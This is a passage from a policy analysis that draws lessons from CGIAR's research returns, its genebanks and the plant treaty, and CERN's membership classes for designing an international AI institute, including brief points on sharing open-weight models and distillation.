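By 2003, CGIAR counted China, India, Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya and Uganda among the countries whose research systems had become stronger. Others had stagnated or declined. The gap in spending also widened. *Rekindling the Slow Magic of Agricultural R&D* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2021) described a shift in public farm research from rich countries towards large middle-income ones, above all China, Brazil and India. In Sub-Saharan Africa, a third of national programmes spent less in 2015 than in 2000, after adjusting for inflation.

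The centres probably caused part of this difference. Their first successes were with rice and wheat because scientists already had decades of experience breeding these crops. Asian breeders therefore had excellent parent plants from the 1960s, while breeders of cassava and millet had much less to start from. The centres also trained many people from their host countries, while training for some of the poorest countries fell sharply.

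But national decisions seem to have mattered more. Evenson and Gollin estimated that access to the centres' germplasm led national programmes to invest 15% more in breeding than they otherwise would have. National breeding resources roughly doubled between 1975 and 1995. Even if the whole 15% effect arose in those years, most of the growth would have happened without it:

2 ÷ 1.15 ≈ 1.74

Without the centres' germplasm, resources would have grown by about 74% instead of 100%, so the germplasm would account for roughly a quarter of the increase. This estimate is an average across many countries and leaves out the effects of training. Even so, it is hard to give CGIAR most of the credit for the strong national systems. Countries with dense rural populations invested more in breeding regardless, and Brazil had begun its own hybrid maize programme in the 1950s, before CGIAR existed.

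CGIAR also doesn't deserve most of the blame for the weak national systems. Stern and colleagues describe how governments in poorer countries cut research spending during the economic reforms of the 1990s, and some national institutes and universities nearly collapsed. Several countries also lost many of their trained scientists to war and HIV/AIDS. A CGIAR centre could keep a few projects going through such a crisis but could not replace a national research budget.

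### Whether the centres draw away staff and money

A shared institution could weaken the national systems it is supposed to help. It could draw good scientists away from public institutes by offering higher pay and better equipment. Donors may prefer to fund a well-known international centre, and a government may decide not to pay for work the centre already does. A poorly funded institute may choose its research to fit the centre's projects, because those projects pay for fuel and field trials. Stern and colleagues thought this last risk was real where national systems depended on the centres for support.

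Evenson and Gollin's 15% figure is the main evidence against the charge that governments used the centres as a substitute for their own breeding and invested less in it. National investment went up. This makes sense, because a government gets more from its own breeders once they have good parent plants to work with. The method is meant to separate the effect of the germplasm from other reasons for spending more, such as population, though it may not do so perfectly.

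Still, the centres may have displaced some national work. When Evenson and Gollin modelled a world without the centres, they assumed that national programmes would have produced 25–50% more varieties than they did. The assumption is reasonable and compatible with the rise in investment, because national breeders with larger budgets could have stopped making crosses that a centre already made for them and worked on something else.

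The charge about staff is harder to settle, because larger breeding budgets do not show where the best breeders went. The centres employed too few people to take a large share of the breeders in a country the size of India. In a country with ten plant breeders, though, losing two to a centre could end a programme. Joint appointments can reduce this risk. One centre shared posts with the University of Nairobi, and a scientist in such a post can work on international projects without leaving the university.

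### What a national AI partner must already have

The closest thing to a parent line in AI is an open-weight model that a national team can adapt. The team might train it further on local languages, test it on questions from local farmers or nurses, and advise the government on whether to use it. A rice variety that suits a country badly is easy to spot by harvest time, but a health assistant that gives fluent, wrong answers in Hausa could stay in use for years. The national partner therefore has to be able to test models, even if it can't build them.

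CGIAR's experience suggests that before the work begins, the partner needs a small team in permanent posts funded by its own government or university. The team also needs enough computing power to use its training, access to local data, and a ministry or regulator that will act on its results. It should be able to repeat the adaptation often, because AI models go out of date much faster than rice varieties. A grant that pays for only one round would leave the country with an old model and no team to update it.

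Many countries don't yet have all this. A shared AI institute could help pay the first salaries, as it might for associates, and reduce its contribution as the government's share rises. It could also offer practical management advice, as ISNAR did. It should fund both from its core budget, since donors are more likely to earmark money for a new model than for a payroll system. In the meantime, it could serve these countries through a team at a regional university that would test models for several neighbouring countries at once.

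## Measuring the return: what CGIAR research earned and who gets the credit

Economists have estimated the monetary value of farm research since the 1950s, and they have studied CGIAR unusually closely. Per dollar of research spending, they have published about seven times as many estimates of the return for CGIAR as for public farm research worldwide. CGIAR has to keep asking donors for money, which probably explains much of the attention.

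### How to calculate a benefit–cost ratio

A benefit–cost ratio (BCR) is the present value of a programme's benefits divided by the present value of its costs:

BCR = Σ Bₜ/(1 + r)ᵗ ÷ Σ Cₜ/(1 + r)ᵗ

Bₜ and Cₜ are the benefits and costs in year t, Σ means summing over all years, and r is the discount rate. Discounting makes later amounts count for less, because money available now could earn a return elsewhere. At a 5% rate, $1 million received in ten years is worth $614,000 today, compared with $463,000 at 8%.

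Suppose a centre spends $10 million today on breeding a better bean. Farmers first harvest it in year 10, and it is worth an extra $5 million a year to them for 20 years.

| | At 5% | At 8% |
|---|---|---|
| Present value of costs | $10 million | $10 million |
| Present value of benefits | $40.2 million | $24.6 million |
| Benefit–cost ratio | 4.0 | 2.5 |

Both ratios are above 1, so the research earned more than the money would have earned at either discount rate. But the choice of rate alone changes the ratio by more than a third.

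### Why published returns cannot simply be averaged

Most studies of farm research instead report an internal rate of return, which is the discount rate at which benefits equal costs. For the bean it is about 14%. This would work like the interest rate on a savings account only if farmers could reinvest every gain at the same 14%, though people often read it that way. Many studies report much higher rates, for which this reading gives absurd results. If the $4 billion that the United States spent on public farm research in 2005 compounded at 50% a year, by 2040 it would be worth more than ten times projected world output.

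Studies that report benefit–cost ratios use different discount rates, and they don't all count the same costs. Some leave out overheads, or the cost of the extension services that persuaded farmers to plant new varieties.

The size of the projects also matters when averaging their ratios. If a $1 million project has a ratio of 50 and a $99 million project has a ratio of 2, the average of the two ratios is 26. But the $100 million spent on both projects earned only $248 million, a ratio of about 2.5.

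### Where the figure of 10:1 comes from

In *The Payoff to Investing in CGIAR Research* (2020), Alston, Pardey and Rao dealt with some of these problems. They started from a University of Minnesota database of studies and added others from a CGIAR list and their own searches. Where they could, they converted each estimate into a benefit–cost ratio at a 5% discount rate. They then dropped forecasts, studies of rich countries and one study they thought irrelevant.

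| | CGIAR | National systems in developing countries |
|---|---|---|
| Studies | 78 | 144 |
| Estimates | 203 | 577 |
| Median ratio | 9.5 | 8.3 |
| Mean ratio | 26.3 | 23.9 |

The means are much higher than the medians because a few estimates are very high, up to 230 for CGIAR and 1,008 for national systems. Alston and colleagues used a regression to allow for differences in crop, method and other features of the studies. It predicted a ratio of 12.0 for CGIAR and 9.9 for national systems, with overlapping margins of error. They concluded that both earned roughly 10:1, and that the true figure was generally between 5:1 and 15:1.

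So these studies give no reason to think that a dollar earns more at CGIAR than in a national system. They also don't show that donors could replace one with the other, because most of the CGIAR studies measured joint work by the centres and national breeders.

The regression used the 722 estimates with complete information, 170 for CGIAR and 552 for national systems. In their article for Issues in Science and Technology, the same economists also give the total as 722 but list 522 for national systems, which is evidently a slip because 170 and 522 add up to 692. The article also counts 341 studies of national research in low- and middle-income countries, but they made that count before removing the forecasts and the studies of rich countries. Neither error affects the median.

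The SoAR Foundation, an American group that promotes farm research, paid for the 2020 report, and CGIAR staff supplied data. Alston and colleagues write that it was meant to encourage donors to revive their support, as far as the evidence justified it. But they are frank about its weaknesses and suspect that published studies tend to overstate returns.

### Two cross-checks

An average of ratios doesn't show how much of CGIAR's spending the studies cover. Alston and colleagues therefore took nine studies that each found benefits of over $1 billion, and compared the combined benefits with everything CGIAR had spent from 1960 to 2010, including its spending on unsuccessful projects. In present value, the benefits came to $1,783 billion and the costs to $59.7 billion.

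| Share of the benefits credited to CGIAR | Benefits | Ratio to all CGIAR costs |
|---|---|---|
| All | $1,783 billion | 29.9 |
| Half | $891 billion | 14.9 |
| A quarter | $446 billion | 7.5 |

Alston and colleagues prefer to credit CGIAR with a quarter of the gains. They assume that half the gains had other causes, such as fertiliser, and that national research systems deserve credit for half of the rest.

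One study, of rice in South and South-East Asia, supplies about two-thirds of the $1,783 billion. Without its $1,173 billion, CGIAR's ratio at a quarter share would be:

0.25 × (1,783 − 1,173) ÷ 59.7 ≈ 2.6

CGIAR would still have paid for itself by this calculation, which includes the cost of breeding Asian rice but leaves out most of the benefit.

The other check starts from growth in farm productivity, which is how much farmers produce from a given amount of land, labour and other inputs. Alston and colleagues estimated the value of all the growth in developing countries since 1961 and credited half of it to public research. Dividing that half by the combined cost of CGIAR and the national research systems gives a benefit-cost ratio between about 7 and 10, depending on the years included. This method can't separate CGIAR's contribution from that of the national systems.

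The journal version, *Payoffs to a half century of CGIAR research* (Alston, Pardey and Rao, 2022), describes the results of the three methods as remarkably similar. This similarity is weaker evidence for a 10:1 ratio than it seems, because the two checks come close to 10:1 only by assuming a particular share of the credit for CGIAR or public research, and nobody has measured those shares. The checks are better evidence that the ratio is above 1. CGIAR would have covered all its costs if it deserved credit for just 3.3% of the benefits in the nine studies.

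### Why other estimates range from 2.7 to 33

| Estimate | Ratio | Benefits | Costs | Discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alston and colleagues | About 10 | Those of the typical published study | Those charged to each project | 5% |
| McClintock and Griffith | At least 2.7 | Five trusted studies, in selected regions | Nearly all CGIAR spending, 1972–2007 | None |
| Rosegrant and colleagues | 33 | Simulated gains from extra funding, 2022–2056 | The extra funding | 8% |

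In *Benefit–cost meta-analysis of investment in the International Agricultural Research Centres*, McClintock and Griffith (2010) wanted a figure that Australia's agency for international farm research could rely on. They began with about 400 studies and scored 17 for transparency and for how well each demonstrated cause and effect. Only five had the yearly figures needed for the analysis, and all five scored well. The benefits came to $29.8 billion and the costs to $11.0 billion, in 2008 dollars.

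They counted benefits only in the agency's own regions, mainly in Asia, the Pacific and southern Africa, but counted the spending of every centre except the African rice centre, so the costs may be too high by a factor of two or more. When they added less certain studies, the ratio rose to 3.9. The figure of 2.7 is therefore cautious in most respects, but they credited the benefits jointly to CGIAR and its partners without adding the partners' costs. If CGIAR deserved half the credit, its own ratio would be about 1.4.

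Rosegrant, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *Benefit–Cost Analysis of Increased Funding for Agricultural Research and Development*, modelled the effects of spending an extra $5.2 billion a year for 35 years, just over half of it on international research. The model, from CGIAR's food policy centre IFPRI, estimates how much the spending would raise yields and how prices and harvests would then change around the world. The extra research would cost $61 billion in present value and bring benefits of $2.1 trillion.

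The discount rate doesn't explain why this is so much higher than 10:1. At the 5% rate that Alston and colleagues used, the ratio would be 43. Rosegrant and colleagues argue that the fair comparison is with the mean of 26, because a large portfolio will include some of the rare, very successful projects. They have a point, but that mean gives small and large projects equal weight, so it isn't the return on a portfolio either.

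The ratio depends more on the model's assumption that when yields rise 10%, farmers supply 10% more at any given price. A reviewer suggested treating the rise as a 10% cut in the cost of producing each tonne instead. When farmers respond weakly to prices, costs would have to fall by much more than 10% to make them supply 10% more, so the reviewer's version reduces the ratio from 33:1 to 13:1. Because one assumption changes the result this much, 33:1 should not be the basis for a budget.

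### Who gets the credit

A centre and a national programme often bred a variety together, as with the rice that Indian breeders adapted to local diseases. Economists have used several rules to divide the benefits between them. A 1993 study of wheat credited CIMMYT, the centre based in Mexico, with 85% of the benefits of a variety if it had made the cross and 50% if it had supplied a parent. CIMMYT's average share was 49%. Many other studies assume that the centre's share is half.

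Alston and colleagues find little evidence for splitting the credit equally, given that national systems outspend CGIAR by about 15 to 1. Spending is a poor guide too, since a single good parent plant can be useful to dozens of national programmes. Alston and colleagues also warn that a centre can't take all the credit for its own varieties, whoever bred the parents, and then claim a large share of the credit for national varieties because it bred their parents.

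No rule can fully solve the problem of dividing the credit. If a variety needed both the centre's parent plant and the national programme's local breeding, the whole gain would have disappeared if either had been missing, so each partner could honestly claim 100% of it.

Knowing what would have happened without the centre is more useful to a donor. Suppose national breeders would have produced an equally good bean five years later. The centre's contribution is then only the first five years of benefits, worth $14 million at a 5% discount rate, and the ratio falls from 4.0 to 1.4. Few studies can establish how long the delay would have been. Studies usually compare the new variety with an old one, as if nobody else would have improved the old one.

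### The studies that nobody wrote

Only 5 of the 203 estimated ratios for CGIAR were 2 or less. That is suspiciously few for research, where many projects fail. Evaluators tend to choose projects they already know did well, and a centre has little reason to pay for a careful study of a crop farmers rejected.

The evidence is also mostly about crops, which account for 188 of the 203 estimates. Livestock has one estimate, and natural resources have five, with a median ratio of 2.9. Very little of this evidence therefore covers CGIAR's move into forestry, fisheries and water.

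Rice dominates even the more careful totals. Two rice studies, one of India and China and the other of Bangladesh, supply about 97% of the net benefits in McClintock and Griffith's set of five studies. The benefits are still real, and a few large successes can pay for many failed projects. But a new institution with a handful of projects could easily have no such success, and the return on rice breeding in the 1970s is weak evidence of what CGIAR would earn on a new programme today.

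Assumptions about timing can also inflate the results. Alston and colleagues criticise two well-regarded studies of African research for assuming that benefits arrive quickly and for ignoring discoveries from other countries. A 2018 study by Nin-Pratt and Magalhães allowed for longer delays and for foreign discoveries, and found an average ratio of 4:1 for national research in 71 countries. This suggests that the usual figures are too high, but it doesn't prove that they are more than double what they should be, because the studies differ in other ways.

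### Measuring the whole Green Revolution

*Two Blades of Grass* (Gollin, Hansen and Wingender, 2021) avoided the problem of selected projects by studying entire economies. It dated the arrival of modern varieties of each crop, then compared yields across 90 developing countries between crops that already had modern varieties and crops that did not. The new varieties raised annual yield growth by up to 1.3 percentage points, and yields in the two groups had not been following different trends before the varieties arrived.

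They then combined these effects with data on the crops each country grew before the Green Revolution. A country that grew mostly wheat and rice stood to gain earlier and more than one that depended on cassava or sorghum. This let them test whether countries with more to gain became richer, without relying on each government's decision to adopt the new seeds.

Gollin and colleagues estimate that modern varieties raised food-crop yields by 44% between 1965 and 2010. If the Green Revolution had come ten years later, they estimate, income per person in developing countries would have been 17% lower in 2010. Without any Green Revolution, it might have been half as high, though they call that scenario somewhat implausible. The ten-year delay is a better comparison because other breeders would surely have made some progress in 45 years.

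These effects are far larger than the value of the extra crops. Gollin and colleagues include the effects of people moving into other jobs as farming needed fewer workers, and they attribute about a fifth of the income gain to slower population growth. Rosegrant and colleagues found a similar gap in their forecast, where counting all the growth in national income would raise the ratio from 33 to about 250.

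Alston and colleagues thought the estimates in a 2019 draft by Gollin and colleagues were much too high. They suspected that the draft exaggerated the effect of yields on income and gave the international centres too much credit. Gollin and colleagues substantially revised the paper before publication, but their estimate of the effect on income is still very large. The main doubt is whether the economies of countries that planted wheat and rice, many of them in Asia, would have grown quickly anyway. This doubt applies less to the yield estimates, because they compare crops.

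The study also doesn't isolate CGIAR's return, because it measures the effect of modern varieties, including the work of national breeders. Gollin and colleagues argue, though, that the first of these varieties came almost entirely from the international centres. Gollin was on CGIAR's impact assessment panel when he worked on early drafts of the study, and he helped review the 2020 report by Alston and colleagues.

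### What an AI institution could measure

A shared AI institute could calculate a benefit–cost ratio for a product such as a system that helps farmers decide when to spray, because its users can be identified and its results have a price. The estimate could be more convincing than CGIAR's if the institute introduced the system one district at a time, in random order, and compared farmers who had it with farmers who were still waiting.

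The return would depend less on the discount rate than it does for crops, and more on what would have happened without the institute. Suppose the institute spends $10 million on the system, which brings farmers $5 million a year for the next three years before it becomes obsolete. The ratio of benefits to costs is 1.4 at a 5% discount rate and 1.3 at 8%. But if a company would have released an equally good free system after one year, only the first year's gain counts, and the ratio falls to 0.5. The institute should therefore estimate, before each project starts, how soon someone else would do the same work.

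An international AI institute would also face CGIAR's problem of shared credit. A company might train the original model, the institute might adapt it, and a national team might test it and correct its mistakes. The partners could agree on how to divide the credit before they know the results, but the division would still be a convention. Publishing the joint return along with what each partner spent would be more informative. The institute should also use a lottery to choose which projects to evaluate, so that failures appear in the record.

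Training is much harder to value. Even the ICTP's survey of where its former students live had no comparison group, and a researcher's most useful work may come 20 years after training.

This method is almost useless for research on preventing an AI disaster. Suppose a disaster would cost $1 trillion. Research costing $100 million would have a benefit-cost ratio of 10 if it lowered the probability of disaster by 0.1 percentage points, but only 1 if it lowered it by 0.01 points. No evaluator could tell these cases apart, so the result would depend on a guess. The institute could instead report whether it found dangerous flaws in AI models and whether developers fixed them.

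A high return also does not mean that governments will commit to an institution. Low- and middle-income countries were the main beneficiaries of CGIAR's research, but they provided only 8.5% of its funding in 2017. Some could not afford to give much, and others could, but their farmers would get the new varieties whether or not their governments paid.

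## Sharing the products: CGIAR genebanks and the plant treaty

Besides giving away finished varieties, CGIAR lets breeders order seed from its genebanks, usually free of charge, and use it to breed their own varieties. A treaty sets the terms for this exchange. Many of the countries that supplied the seed expected companies that profited from it to pay something back, but very few companies have.

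### What a genebank does

A genebank keeps living samples of crops and their wild relatives so that breeders can use them later. Each distinct sample is called an accession. One might be a rice variety that farmers in a single valley grew a century ago but no longer plant. It may yield poorly but carry resistance to a disease that breeders now struggle with.

Eleven CGIAR centres offer 724,191 accessions, according to CGIAR's 2025 report to the treaty's governing body. FAO's *Report on Implementation and Operations of the Multilateral System* (2025) gives 809,387 for the same centres. Most of the difference is at CIMMYT, the maize and wheat centre, which has been retiring old breeding material.

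To keep seed alive, genebank staff store it cold and dry, keep testing whether it germinates, and grow a fresh crop when too little of it does. Potatoes, bananas and cassava grow from cuttings, so the centres keep them as tiny plants in test tubes or, increasingly, as deep-frozen tissue. Most of the seed accessions have a copy in a second genebank and another in the Svalbard Global Seed Vault in the Norwegian Arctic, in sealed boxes that the vault's staff may not open.

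The centres also check that they are not exporting pests with the seed. In 2024 their laboratories tested 369,878 samples and rejected 8.1%. They found contamination in 3.6% of the genebank samples due for export and sent clean replacements.

Genebanks that lose funding for a few years can permanently lose samples from their collections, so CGIAR protects their budget. The figures in Milach and Sundstrom show the genebanks receiving $26.5 million in both 2025 and 2026, while every other programme's funding changed. The money donors earmarked for genebanks fell from $8.8 million to $4.9 million, and CGIAR made up the difference from unearmarked funds. Genebanks now receive almost a quarter of the unearmarked money for programmes.

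An endowment suits this kind of work better than yearly grants. The Crop Trust, a foundation that supports genebanks, had an endowment worth $398 million at the end of 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. The trust gave the CGIAR genebanks $5.3 million in 2024, partly under agreements that fund certain collections permanently.

### From common heritage to a standard contract

For much of the twentieth century, plant collectors carried seed across borders with few formalities. In 1983 the member states of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) adopted a non-binding undertaking that treated crop diversity as a common heritage, open to everyone. Developing countries soon pointed out that this was lopsided, because companies could breed from their farmers' free seed and then claim exclusive rights over the result.

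The 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity instead recognised each state's sovereign rights over the genetic resources in its territory, so a user must get the government's consent and agree terms with it. That may work for a medicinal plant from one forest, but a modern wheat can have ancestors from dozens of countries, and no breeder could negotiate with all of them.

The International Treaty on Plant Genetic Resources for Food and Agriculture, in force since June 2004, is a compromise between the two. Member states keep their sovereignty but use it to place their public collections of certain crops in a shared pool, the Multilateral System. Every provider supplies material from the pool under the same contract. The pool covers 35 food crops and 29 forages, but negotiators left out soybean and groundnut, among others. The CGIAR centres put their own collections under the treaty in 2006.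 The treaty now has 155 members, but China and Russia have not joined.

### How a transfer works

Suppose a breeder at a Kenyan seed company wants an old bean that resists a fungus. The terms for getting it are the same everywhere, and the *Standard Material Transfer Agreement* used by IPK, a large German genebank, sets them out.

1. The breeder asks for the seed. The treaty promises access to people and organisations in member countries, but genebanks often supply others too. Of the 116,763 agreements that FAO had recorded by August 2025, 10,449 were with recipients in countries outside the treaty.
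2. The breeder accepts the contract by signing it or clicking a box online. The genebank sends the seed promptly, with what it knows about the seed's origin, and may charge no more than its minimal costs.
3. The breeder may use the seed for research, breeding and training, as long as the purpose is food or agriculture. Developing a drug or an industrial chemical from it is outside the contract.
4. The breeder may not claim a patent or any other right that limits access to the seed, or to its genetic parts, "in the form received". A new variety bred from the seed is a different thing, and the breeder may protect it. The wording leaves room for argument about a gene that someone has isolated and altered.
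5. If the breeder passes the seed on, the next user must accept the same contract. After reporting the transfer, the breeder has no further responsibility for what that user does. With a half-finished variety, the breeder can choose who gets it and charge for it.
6. Once the breeder sells a finished variety, a payment may be due to the treaty's Benefit-sharing Fund, which supports crop diversity projects in developing countries.

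Payment is compulsory only if the variety contains material from the pool and the seller prevents others from using it for research and breeding. The rate is 1.1% of sales after a 30% deduction:

0.011 × 0.7 = 0.0077, or 0.77% of sales

A company with $10 million in yearly sales of such a bean would owe $77,000 a year. If others are free to breed from the bean, the company owes nothing, though the contract encourages voluntary payments. This exemption is large because plant breeders' rights, the usual form of protection in Europe, normally allow rivals to breed from a protected variety, whereas a patent often does not.

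A company can instead choose to pay 0.5% on all its sales of that crop, for ten years at a time, whatever the varieties contain. This is cheaper only if more than about 65% of those sales would otherwise be liable for the 0.77% (0.5 ÷ 0.77 ≈ 0.65). Few companies are likely to exceed that share.

A genebank has little reason to take a customer to arbitration over a payment that would go to somebody else. The contract therefore gives FAO the right to demand information from both sides and to start a dispute itself, acting for the treaty's members.

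### Seven million samples and $824,680

By August 2025, genebanks and breeding programmes had reported sending more than 7 million samples under the contract. CGIAR's centres sent about 6.1 million of these, 80% of them to developing countries and former planned economies. Most of the centres' samples were improved plants from their breeding programmes, and genebank accessions made up about 30% in recent years. Of the samples CGIAR's genebanks sent to outsiders between 2019 and 2023, 80% went to universities, research institutes and national organisations, and 9% went to companies.

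FAO's *Benefit-sharing Fund* (2025) lists everything the fund had received since it began.

| Source | Received by 16 May 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary gifts from treaty members | $33.1 million | 90% |
| International Fund for Agricultural Development | $1.5 million | 4% |
| Voluntary gifts from seed industry bodies | $1.4 million | 4% |
| Commercial users, under the contract | $0.8 million | 2% |

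Six organisations had made user payments, totalling $824,680. Nunhems, a Dutch vegetable seed company, paid 89% of that, and one of the others paid $218. The total comes to about 12 cents for each sample sent. Norway alone gave the fund 14 times that total.

The income is low partly because breeding takes so long. The exemption for varieties that others may breed from probably matters more, and a company that dislikes the terms can often find similar material elsewhere. The treaty's main benefit to poor countries is the seed itself, so the low income does not mean that it has achieved little. But the income is far below what many of these countries had expected, and the shortfall has left the fund dependent on a few European donors. According to FAO's *Report of the Secretary* (2025), the fund's latest round paid for 28 projects worth just over $11 million, and by June 2025 about $3 million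 was available for the next.

Many governments have also been slow to share. FAO counts about 5.8 million accessions in the world's genebanks, and about 2.6 million of them are listed as available through the pool. The United States lists 526,182 of its 622,683 accessions, India lists 26,363 of 278,278, and Argentina, Chile and Morocco list none. Those three countries may simply not have done the paperwork, but governments that doubt they will get anything in return would also be likely to list none.

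### Twelve years of negotiation, and no agreement

Members began trying to reform the system in 2013. *Summary of the Eleventh Session of the Governing Body* (Tsioumani, Muzurakis and colleagues, 2025) describes the three disputes that stopped them.

Most governments wanted companies to pay a regular subscription for access to the whole pool, which would bring in money sooner and more predictably. Some developed countries insisted on also keeping the option of paying for a single transfer, which they thought would attract more users. Different regions proposed rates that in some cases differed tenfold.

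Switzerland proposed extending the pool to all plants used for food and agriculture. Developed countries argued that a bigger pool would bring in more paying users. Developing countries were reluctant to offer more crops when the existing ones had earned so little.

The hardest dispute was about digital sequence data, the computer record of a plant's DNA. A breeder can search these records for a useful gene and in some cases recreate it by editing another plant, without ordering the seed. The contract applies to people who receive seed, so that breeder owes nothing. Developing countries wanted compulsory payments for using the data. Some developed countries replied that the data fell outside the treaty and that payments should be voluntary. This disagreement largely caused an earlier collapse of the talks in 2019. The biodiversity convention has since set up its own mechanism for sequence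 data, which includes the Cali Fund, but the mechanism is not legally binding.

The Governing Body met in Lima from 24 to 29 November 2025 to settle all three. On the last evening its Swiss chair, Alwin Kopše, proposed adopting a new contract at once and leaving the payment rates and the list of crops to the next session. An advisory group would study sequence data. Developing countries would have accepted single transfers, and a contract with no compulsory payment for sequence data, before knowing the payment rates.

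They refused, and several also objected to receiving a complicated legal text late in the evening, in English only, after days of closed meetings. Ramakrishnan and Fernandez Pradel (2025) wrote in *Seed Treaty*, a report for the campaign group Third World Network, that the proposal clearly favoured developed countries. The European countries that spoke, along with Canada, South Korea and the United States, saw it as a route to a full agreement at the next session. The Governing Body decides by consensus, so the objections blocked the proposal. The session closed just after midnight on 30 November, with the proposal only noted in its report.

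This ended the formal reform process. The Governing Body normally meets every two years, so the 2006 contract and payment rates will probably stay in force until at least late 2027. The United States had said it had no mandate to keep negotiating if the new contract was not adopted.

The refusal was understandable because users had paid so little over 18 years, but it leaves developing countries with the contract they were complaining about. Seed exchange has continued regardless, and international genebanks sent out more than 73,000 samples in 2025. They can do this because donors fund them, whereas a genebank that relied on user fees would have closed long ago.

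### Seeds and model weights

Open-weight AI models, like seeds, are cheap to copy. A farmer can grow enough seed from one packet to plant a field within a few seasons, and anyone with enough storage can copy a model's weights exactly in a few hours.

Nobody can recall seed or model weights once they have been shared, but with seed this rarely matters. The main danger is a pest or disease, and the centres test for that before export. A capable AI model might help someone attack computer networks or make a weapon. Users who hold the weights can also train away its safeguards, and their copies will keep working after the developer discovers a problem. It would be reckless to share a dangerous model the way the plant treaty shares seed, by supplying anyone who asks, not tracking individual samples, and releasing each user from responsibility for the next.

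So the treaty's terms have to be judged separately for models safe enough to publish and for models that users may use only through the institution's own computers.

| Treaty term | Weights that users download | Model that stays on the institution's computers |
|---|---|---|
| One standard contract for all users | Carries over | Carries over, with checks on who the user is |
| Free or at-cost access | Carries over | Partly: every use consumes compute |
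| Use for stated purposes only | Hard to enforce | Enforceable, since the institution can monitor use and cut off access |
| No exclusive rights over the original | Carries over | Hardly needed, since users never hold the original |
| Passing it on under the same contract | Carries over as a licence condition | Does not carry over: users should not share access |
| No tracking of individual items | Acceptable | Does not carry over |
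| Outside body that can start a dispute | Carries over | Carries over |

Testing before export also applies to AI models, but it gives less protection. Laboratory staff know which viruses to look for in a potato, while testers of an AI model can miss an ability that users discover months later. An institution that is unsure about a model should therefore keep it on its own computers first, because it can publish the weights later but can't recall them once they are published.

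AI has a close equivalent of the sequence data problem. Through distillation, a company can put many questions to a model and train its own model on the answers, getting much of the value without copying any weights. A contract that charged only for products containing the original model would not cover this, just as the seed contract does not cover a gene recreated from sequence data. The institution's contract should cover models trained on its model's output from the beginning. Enforcement would be difficult because a distilled model may carry no clear sign of its origin, whereas a crop's pedigree and DNA can show where it came from.

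Payment could work better for AI than it has for seed. An AI product can reach the market within weeks, and if the institution ran a model on its own computers, it would know how much each company used it. It could then charge by use, without waiting for companies to report their sales, and give universities in poorer countries a free allowance. For weights that anyone can download, it would be safer to budget as if users will pay nothing.

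Permanent funding suits genebanks because a bean from 1950 may contain a gene that breeders need in 2050. It would be mostly wasted on old AI models, which are usually of little practical use after five years. Collections of recordings in small languages, or of medical images from many countries, are more like a genebank's holdings and would justify an endowment.

Those collections could also provoke the same grievance as the seeds did. A country might contribute health records or recordings of its languages, and then find a foreign company selling it the resulting product. The institution should agree on what contributors will get before it collects anything, since removing data from a trained model is very difficult. Computing time and free use of the finished model would be better promises than a share of future sales. The founders should also let a majority tighten the terms for future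 releases. A consensus rule held up a seed contract for 12 years, and a similar rule could prevent an AI institution from responding quickly to a new danger.

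## Deciding who may join: CERN membership classes and the SESAME synchrotron

A genebank can send seed to almost everyone who asks, but time on a particle accelerator or in a data centre is limited, so the founders of such a facility have to decide which countries may use it, what each should pay and who gets a vote. CERN offers several levels of participation at different prices. SESAME, the laboratory in Jordan, admitted governments from its region as full members, including some that do not recognise one another.

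### CERN's four classes

A government can take part in CERN in four main ways. The numbers below come from CERN's *Our Member States*.

| Class | Who is in it | What it pays | Council | Jobs and contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member | 25 states | A contribution in proportion to net national income | Full vote | Full access |
| Associate member | 11 states | A reduced contribution | A seat except in closed sessions, no vote | Access reduced in line with the fee |
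| Observer | Japan, the United States, the EU and UNESCO | No regular share of the budget | Open sessions only, no vote | None from this status |
| Cooperation agreement | 45 states, including Japan and the United States | Whatever it agrees for each project | No seat | None from this status |

Net national income is roughly what a country's residents earn in a year, after allowing for wear on buildings and machines. Richer members pay more but have no more votes. According to Chatham House, each member sends two delegates to the Council, one for the government and one for the country's scientists, but casts a single vote, so Bulgaria's vote counts as much as Germany's. In CGIAR's council, by contrast, a few large funders can block a decision. Equal voting probably works at CERN because every voting member pays a full share and the members want similar things from a physics laboratory.

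In 2010 CERN opened membership and associate membership to countries anywhere in the world. Israel, which joined in 2014, is still the only full member outside Europe. The associates are Brazil, Chile, Croatia, Cyprus, India, Ireland, Latvia, Lithuania, Pakistan, Türkiye and Ukraine. For some countries this status is a trial period of two to five years before full membership, and in February 2026 Cernipedia's *CERN Associate Member States* listed Cyprus at that stage. No African country is a member or an associate.

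### What a poorer country's fee buys

Pakistan, an associate, is a useful example. Suppose, in round numbers, that CERN's members contribute 1.2 billion Swiss francs a year, that Pakistan's national income is 1.5% of their combined income, and that an associate pays a tenth of the full rate:

1.2 billion × 0.015 = 18 million francs a year as a full member

18 million × 0.1 = 1.8 million francs a year as an associate

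These figures illustrate the rule and are not Pakistan's actual bill. For the smaller sum, Pakistan can send non-voting delegates to most Council meetings. Its citizens have some access to CERN's jobs and training, and its companies have some chance of winning contracts. CERN calls this last benefit "industrial return", because part of what a government pays comes back to its own industry.

In this example, full membership would cost another 16.2 million francs a year and bring full access to jobs and contracts, along with one vote out of 26. A country whose companies can build accelerator parts might recover much of the extra cost. A country with few such companies would be paying mostly for the vote and could probably do more for its physicists by spending the money at home.

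So the reduced fee is a good deal for Pakistan. But India, which has more than twice as many people as the 25 member states combined, has no vote on what CERN builds because it is an associate member.

### Taking part without joining

Physicists can often work at CERN even if their government is not a member. CERN spends much of its budget on accelerators and pays only part of the cost of the experiments that use them. Universities and funding agencies pay most of the rest, under agreements that list the money and equipment each will supply. More than 600 institutes use CERN's facilities, and many American physicists take part although their government has no vote.

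This route depends on having a funding agency that can afford a share of an experiment. Iran and Palestine have cooperation agreements with CERN, but South Africa is the only country in Sub-Saharan Africa with one. Ghana, Rwanda, Tanzania and several others have what CERN calls "scientific contacts".

CERN also provides training and equipment to people from countries outside its membership. It takes some of their students for the summer, supports physics schools abroad, and donates computer servers that no longer meet its needs. These schemes reach people whose governments would never pay a fee. But a summer student has no guarantee of a research post afterwards, which was the problem Salam designed the ICTP associateship to avoid.

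### How CERN broke with Russia

Russia was an observer at CERN when it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. The Council suspended that status on 8 March. On 25 March it also suspended the observer status of the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research, an intergovernmental centre north of Moscow.

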